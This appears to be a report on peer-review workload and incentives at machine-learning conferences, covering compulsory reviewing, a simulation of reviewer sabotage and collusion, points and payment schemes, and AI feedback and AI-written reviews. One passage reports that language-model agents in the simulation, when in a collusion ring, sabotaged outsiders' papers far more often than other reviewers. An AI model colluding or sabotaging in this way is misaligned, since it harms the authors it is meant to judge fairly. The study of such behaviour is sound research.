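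ICML similarly requires anyone with four or more papers to serve in some role, and the chairs may reject all the papers of a reviewer or area chair who fails in their duties.

### How compulsion can lower care

Suppose a researcher has six hours for reviewing. As a volunteer, she accepts two papers and spends three hours on each. If the conference requires six reviews and threatens to reject her own papers unless she submits them, she may find another 12 hours, or she may spend one hour on each paper. If she spends one hour on each, the conference gets three times as many reviews from her but no more of her time. The threat gives her no reason to spend longer, since chairs can easily see whether a review has arrived but not whether she checked the proof.

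Authors who are required to review often can't refuse unsuitable papers. Zhong reports that AAAI told its 2026 reviewers to do their best with papers outside their expertise. Since July 2025, ACL Rolling Review has let qualified authors ask for an exemption on grounds of expertise, but it generally doesn't accept lack of time as a reason. When tired reviewers can't refuse papers, their fatigue is more likely to show up as shorter or more careless reviews, which are harder to count than refusals.

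The evidence that drafted reviewers do worse is thin. The analysis of NeurIPS 2020 mentioned earlier found their reviews only marginally worse than those of invited reviewers. At ICML 2026, 79% of the reviewers the chairs caught breaking the ban on AI were reviewing in return for their own submissions, but such reviewers probably made up most of the pool. Neither conference's data compares reviews the same person wrote when required to and when volunteering.

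### Reviewers who are also competitors

Requiring authors to review also means that competitors judge one another. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated what could happen if some reviewers abuse this position. They ran 6,660 simulated conferences with up to 10,000 researchers, who write papers, review rivals' work in panels of four and try to get as many of their own papers accepted as possible. With honest reviewers, the model accepts 27% of papers and produces about as much disagreement as the NeurIPS 2021 experiment found.

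The simulated reviewers can cheat by sabotage, scoring a rival's paper two steps too low, or by collusion, giving an ally's paper the top score. The conference audits 1% of dishonest reviews and bars the reviewers who wrote them from submitting for two rounds.

Under a rule like ICLR's, which lets only people with an accepted paper review, sabotage helps those who qualify, because only they can push a rival's paper below the acceptance line and perhaps free a place for their own. With honest reviewing, qualified people had 0.285 papers accepted per round and others had 0.282. With sabotage, the figures were 0.316 and 0.287.

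Li and colleagues then let the population grow from 500 to 2,000, with newcomers as able as everyone else. They varied how long an acceptance keeps someone qualified and compared the acceptance rates of established researchers and newcomers.

| Time an acceptance counts | Established researchers' lead, honest reviewing | Their lead with sabotage and collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |
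| 24 rounds (about three years) | 0.5 points | 3.2 points |

A longer period is fairer to newcomers if everyone is honest, but less fair otherwise. With sabotage and collusion, the lead was smaller in larger surges, at between 1.7 and 2.6 points when the population reached 5,000.

Based on the model, tying submission limits to past review scores also seems like a bad idea. Reviewers sabotaged 10% of the time when everyone had the same limit and 61% of the time when higher scores earned a higher limit.

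Collusion depends mostly on how the conference assigns papers. If an author has m allies among A possible reviewers and each paper gets R reviewers at random, the chance that at least one is an ally is approximately

R × m ÷ A

which shrinks as the conference grows. If allies can bid on the paper and the software grants each bid with probability π, the chance is at least

1 − (1 − π)^m

however large the conference is. The table applies this to a ring of 20 people among 10,000 reviewers.

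| Assignment | Chance that an ally reviews the paper | Share of the ring's papers accepted because of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 87% | 43% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | over 99% | 71% |

Bids also help reviewers get papers they know something about, which take less effort to judge. To disrupt collusion, NeurIPS relied less on bids in 2025, which probably made some honest reviewers' work harder. For 2026, NeurIPS threatens to reject all of colluders' papers and may inform their employers and other conferences.

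The simulation shows what ambitious reviewers could gain by cheating, but not how many cheat. Its agents weigh each act of sabotage against the risk of an audit, whereas many real reviewers would never consider sabotage. Li and colleagues also ran 90 simulated conferences with language models as the researchers. Members of a ring sabotaged outsiders far more often than other reviewers did (75% against 12% of opportunities for one model, under equal limits), but this is weak evidence of how people behave. The simulation does not include workload or fatigue.

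### Free registration, credits and badges

In 2026, ICML offered free registration to the top 25% of its reviewers, about 4,500 people. Zhong estimates that NeurIPS gave free registration to more than 1,900 reviewers in 2025. Neither figure comes with a comparison of reviews before and after the offer, so it is unclear whether free registration changed anyone's behaviour. It may also be worth less to some reviewers now that ICML no longer requires authors to attend.

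If area chairs' ratings decide who wins a prize for good reviews, reviewers have a reason to write longer ones. Dudík and colleagues found that each extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.2 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Longer reviews may get higher ratings because they are better, but Dudík and colleagues also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful. The prize could then add work for reviewers, who write the extra text, and for authors, who have to answer it.

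Zhong proposes a currency called OpenReview Points that researchers would earn and spend at several conferences. The values below are only illustrations.

| Earning points | Spending points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary review: 1 | Getting out of a reviewing duty: 5 |
| Emergency review: 2 | Excusing a co-author from reviewing: 10 |
| Recognition as an outstanding reviewer: 3 more | An extra expert reviewer for a disputed paper: 50 |
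| | Free registration: 100 |

At these rates, a reviewer would have to write 100 ordinary reviews, or five at each of 20 conferences, to earn free registration. An author would also deposit ten points with each submission and lose them if the paper was rejected and judged not to be a fair attempt. Those points take ten ordinary reviews to earn, about three times as many as a paper receives. The deposit is the part of the scheme most likely to reduce the total load, because it discourages weak submissions. The exemptions would let an exhausted researcher skip a year, which could relieve fatigue, but somebody else would have to write those reviews.

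Zhong would forbid people to sell or give away points, and would charge more points for repeated purchases. Newcomers would start with a free allowance. Other reviewers and the area chair could vote to deduct points for a poor review, a penalty small enough to use far more often than rejection. Critics worry that points would turn reviewing into a game and add bureaucracy. Zhong replies that conferences already run on incentives, but concedes that the full system may be too much to introduce at once. Zhong has no data on how the system would work, and it would need several conferences to agree on how many points each purchase takes.

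Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, want authors to rate the reviews they receive and reviewers to earn formal accreditation. Because authors tend to punish reviewers who criticise them, they would rate a review's summary and strengths before seeing its weaknesses. Zhong objects that the quality of a review depends largely on whether its criticisms are sound, and that reviewers could raise their ratings by praising every paper. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't deal with poor negative reviews, which are probably what authors complain about most. The proposal is untested, and Zhong also doubts that accreditation through digital badges would motivate many people.

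### Paying reviewers

The trials of cash payments come from journals. In 2014, the economists Chetty, Saez and Sándor published an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. They gave some referees six weeks to report and others four, and offered part of the four-week group $100 for meeting the deadline. The shorter deadline made referees much faster, and the money made them faster still. Neither had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of the reports. More recently, the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered $250 to some of the people it invited to review. About 53% of them agreed, compared with 48% of those not offered money. The paid reviewers' reports came in about a day sooner but were no better.

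Paying reviewers could displace goodwill. Someone who reviews out of duty may start to see it as a badly paid job, and feel free to refuse or to do only what the fee seems to cover. The economists' experiment offers some evidence against this, because referees who had received cash were no slower after the payments stopped than others with the same deadline. But it tested only one journal over a fairly short period. Zhong's points might pose a greater risk, because people who would have reviewed from conscience could decide that giving up points is enough to excuse them.

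Paying reviewers is also poorly suited to conferences. At a journal, payment got slightly more people to agree to review, but conferences already require most of their reviewers to serve. At $250 each, the 125,048 reviews that ICLR had collected by early November would have cost about $31 million. Payment might still make the work feel less thankless, but it wouldn't give reviewers more time during the review period.

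### AI feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

ICLR tested an AI tool in 2025 that commented on reviews after reviewers had submitted them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe the trial, which covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers, in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly chose about half of the reviews for feedback. The tool used five calls to a language model to draft and check suggestions on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs saw the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them. The tool gave feedback on 18,946 reviews, typically three or four suggestions each.

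Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group over a comparable period. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, but selecting a review for feedback added only 14 words on average because most reviewers changed nothing. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This figure does not apply to the average review, because the pairs came only from reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Feedback had no significant effect on acceptance rates.

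Thakkar and colleagues did not measure fatigue or report how long reviewers spent on the revisions. The tool almost certainly added work, because it sent people back to reviews they had already finished. Authors also wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. The researchers interpret this as greater engagement, but it could also mean a slightly heavier load, since the NeurIPS chairs blamed long exchanges with authors for wearing reviewers out.

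In interviews and a survey, Chen and colleagues found that reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgment. The tool therefore seems better suited to improving a review's wording than to saving effort.

### AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI gave an AI-written review to all 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. The system assessed each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews were labelled as AI-written and contained no scores or recommendations.

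Authors, reviewers and chairs gave 5,834 survey responses, each about one human or AI review. They rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table gives some of the differences on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Criterion | AI compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
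| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Containing technical errors | 0.22 worse |

The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were AI-written, so their opinions of AI may have affected their ratings. A separate test by Biswas and colleagues avoids this problem. They inserted 783 errors into copies of published papers, and the system found 64% of them, while a single prompt to the same kind of model found 43%. The system did worst on significance, finding 45%.

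The pilot did not reduce anyone's workload, because AAAI kept all its human reviewers. Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long and added mental work for authors and other reviewers. If four people per paper each spent ten minutes reading the AI review, that would take about 15,000 hours in total. Replacing one human review per paper, at three hours each, would instead have saved about 69,000 hours. However, 49% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI had missed points that a human would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed. Biswas and colleagues reported no measure of reviewers' time or fatigue.

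### AI as the reviewer's assistant

The tools at ICLR and AAAI gave reviewers more to read, but an assistant could save them time. The best evidence on this is ICML's randomised comparison of its two AI policies, with 1,008 reviewers under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Across 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the scores, reviewers' confidence and area chairs' ratings were practically identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 200 characters longer.

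Three-quarters of the reviewers who used AI said it saved time. If they were right, the permissive policy relieved reviewers without visibly changing the results. But many people in the banned group used AI anyway, which makes any difference harder to detect. And 36.5% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy admitted using AI in a way it prohibited, such as asking for a paper's weaknesses, so some of the time saved may have come from letting AI judge the papers. Area chairs' ratings may not reveal this, since an AI-written criticism can look thorough but be wrong.

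Self-reported time savings may also be too high. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which ChatGPT helped reviewers put their judgments into words but did not save them time, because they had to check what it wrote.

NeurIPS planned a 2026 trial of AI help in reviewing with three conditions: no AI, open-ended use of a built-in assistant, and use with more structured guidance. Area chairs would rate the reviews without knowing the condition. The listed outcomes include the effect on reviews and how people used the assistant, but not the hours they spent.

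ICML could study fatigue with records it already has, by checking how many reviewers from each randomised group return in 2027 and how thorough their reviews are. Return rates alone would be weak evidence, because reciprocal reviewing will bring many reviewers back whether or not they are tired.
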